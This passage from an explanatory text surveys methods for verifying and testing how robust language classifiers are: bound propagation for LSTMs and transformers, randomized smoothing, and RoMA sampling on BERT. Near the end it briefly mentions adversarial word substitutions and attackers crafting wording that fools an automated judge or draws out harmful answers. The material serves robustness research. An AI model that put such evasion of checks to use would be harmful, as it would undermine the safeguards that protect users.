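where x(t) is the word's vector and h(t−1) the previous hidden state. For a sentence of known length, a verifier can unroll the network by making one copy of this calculation for each word. The result is a feed-forward network that receives a new word at every layer.

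Reluplex could in principle handle such a network, but the network grows with the length of the text. With 100 nodes in the hidden state, a 200-word review needs 20,000 ReLU nodes, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. A proof would apply only to texts of that length.

Errors in the bounds also accumulate from word to word. If each word makes the range of a value 1.5 times as wide, the range is about 3,300 times as wide after 20 words. Jia and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may explain why their recurrent networks had fewer certificates than their convolutional ones.

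Most recurrent networks for text are more complicated than the formula above. For example, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) multiplies its stored values by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each value to keep. The gates and the stored values both depend on the input, so their product is not piecewise linear, and Reluplex cannot represent it.

A verifier can still bound the product. IBP does this by multiplying the limits of the two factors in all four combinations and taking the smallest and largest results. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the stored value between −1 and 2, the combinations give −0.2, 0.4, −0.6 and 1.2, so the product lies between −0.6 and 1.2.

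A linear bound keeps more information. For a gate g and a stored value v with the same limits, neither g − 0.2 nor v + 1 can be negative. Their product cannot be negative either, which gives

g·v ≥ 0.2·v − g + 0.2

A verifier can pass this bound back through earlier layers, as CROWN does with its lines for ReLUs. Casadio and colleagues describe POPQORN (2019), which uses linear bounds for LSTMs and other recurrent networks.

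A later tool, Cert-RNN, uses zonotopes, which keep track of how values depend on one another. Suppose two values both equal 1 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Intervals place each value between 0.5 and 1.5, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. A zonotope keeps e as a shared unknown, so the difference is exactly 0. According to Casadio and colleagues, Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds than POPQORN and was significantly faster.

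Another method, ARC, saves work by reusing hidden states. If two altered sentences differ only in the last word, the network has the same hidden state before that word in both, so ARC calculates it once.

### Bounding attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention instead of processing the words in order. The network compares each word with the others by multiplying pairs of values and adding the products. Softmax converts the results into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average information from the words. Unlike the weights in an ordinary layer, which are fixed after training, these weights depend on the input, so a small change to the input affects both the weights and the values they multiply.

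In Jia and colleagues' rule for the softmax step, a word's weight is largest when its own comparison score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest. If the first of two words has a score between 1 and 2 and the second has a score between 0 and 1, the first word's weight is between 0.5 and e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881, and the second word's weight is between 0.119 and 0.5.

These limits don't require the weights to add up to 1. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average must be 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0.619 to 1.381. Such errors grow as they pass through many layers.

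Linear bounds are tighter here too. A verifier can break softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, then bound each part. An exponential curve lies above its tangents and, between any two of its points, below the straight line joining them. Between 0 and 1, for example, e^x is at most 1 + 1.718x and at least 1.649(x + 0.5), the tangent at 0.5.

Casadio and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2020) with an algorithm for verifying transformers with self-attention. It calculates a lower bound to show that the correct label keeps the highest score. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes. Casadio and colleagues say DeepT can handle much larger networks than the earlier method, although their own table lists both at roughly a million parameters.

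### How large the networks can be

The table gives the approximate sizes that Casadio and colleagues list. A ball here is the region within a small distance of the word vectors, so it does not correspond to a list of real substitutions.

| Method | Network | Permitted change | Parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casadio and colleagues | Feed-forward, on sentence embeddings | Boxes around variations; balls | 10,000 | Proof |
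| Jia and colleagues | LSTM, convolutional, attention and others | Word substitution | 100,000 | Proof |
| POPQORN | Recurrent, LSTM | Ball | 100,000 | Proof |
| Cert-RNN | Recurrent, LSTM | Ball | 100,000 | Proof |
| Shi and colleagues | Transformer | Ball | 1 million | Proof |
| DeepT | Transformer | Ball | 1 million | Proof |
| Randomized smoothing | Transformer | Word substitution and others | 100 million to 1 billion | Probabilistic |

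The 2025 verification competition also included transformers, but only very small ones that classify images. Kaulen and colleagues describe two, with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one to make verification easier. The networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the permitted change was a single colour level out of 255. BERT, a widely used text transformer, has 110 million parameters in its basic version, roughly 1,500 times as many.

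*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest bounding method, produced no usable certificate for BERT because its intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the network's answers. For text, it changes words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise to numbers. The studies that Casadio and colleagues list used between 5,000 and 30,050 samples and allowed an error probability between 0.1% and 5%.

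Choosing the noise is difficult because a wide range of substitutions can destroy the meaning. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an earlier method, gained some robustness only by lowering accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes the drop to SAFER's noise, which connects many unrelated words, much like the chains that join "good" to "terrible". Its own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of examples on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each.

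### Measuring a language model by sampling

When a network's robustness can't be certified, a tester can still estimate how often random changes to a text cause an error. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) does this with RoMA, which fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence in wrong labels.

The previous section's comparison with exact counting also comes from this study. Levy and Perl present it as a result for ACAS Xu, but exact counting timed out on all five ACAS Xu networks, so there was nothing to compare. The agreement to within one percentage point comes from six small artificial networks with failure rates between 10.6% and 95.35%, so it provides no evidence about rare failures.

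For the language test, Levy and colleagues used two versions of BERT trained to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One had performed best during training, and the other was the final version. For each of 1,821 test sentences, they made up to 1,000 altered copies by replacing randomly chosen words with close neighbours in Word2Vec, a standard set of word vectors.

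| | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with normally distributed scores | 81.60% | 75.07% |
| Correct after word changes | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Correct after typing errors, estimated from a sample | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Correct after typing errors, counted exhaustively | 94.61% | 93.84% |

The word test took less than 36 minutes on the full set. It is unclear whether the test's averages include the sentences whose scores were not normally distributed.

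To test typing errors, Levy and colleagues replaced each character in turn with every other letter. A sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 such variations, so they could try them all. This helped because the scores were not normally distributed, even after RoMA's transformation. The estimates from 500 sentences were still within 0.2 percentage points of the full count.

The choice of word vectors may have affected the first result. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together because people use opposites in similar sentences, which is why the lists that Jia and colleagues used came from adjusted vectors. If the test replaced "good" with "bad", changing the label would be correct, but RoMA would count it as a failure.

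These averages are for random changes, not attacks. When a genetic algorithm chose the substitutions, the normally trained IMDB network classified only 7.9% of reviews correctly, but the networks and texts differ too much to compare the results directly.

Despite the paper's title, BERT is small compared with current chat models, which have billions of parameters. RoMA only queries the model, so size alone doesn't prevent its use on larger ones. But it needs a probability for each label, which restricts it to models that act as classifiers.

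### When there is no single correct answer

A chatbot usually produces text instead of choosing a label. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take certain painkillers with a glass of wine. "No" and "You should avoid alcohol with these tablets" are different outputs, but both may be correct. The usual definition of robustness requires the output to stay the same throughout a region of inputs, so it would count a harmless change of wording as a failure.

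The tester therefore needs a judge to decide whether each answer is acceptable. A person can do this for a few hundred answers, but a larger test needs a program, which will make mistakes. If 300 random versions of a question all produce acceptable answers, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the judge misses a fifth of the bad answers, that limit rises to 1.25%. An attacker may also find wording that fools the judge but not the chatbot.

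The region is equally hard to define. Someone who wants a harmful answer can enter any text, not just a slightly changed version of an innocent question. A proof about synonyms or spelling mistakes would rule out only a small part of what they could try.

Even tasks with a narrower range of correct outputs, such as translation, are hard to certify. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for such tasks.

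One practical option, suggested by safeNLP's designers, is to verify only a small classifier that filters questions before they reach a larger model. For example, the filter could recognise the question "Are you a robot?" and return a fixed answer without involving the language model. Such a filter has two labels and a few thousand parameters, and a solver can check its behaviour within a given region of the embedding space. The filter may still miss a version of the question whose embedding lies outside every verified region.
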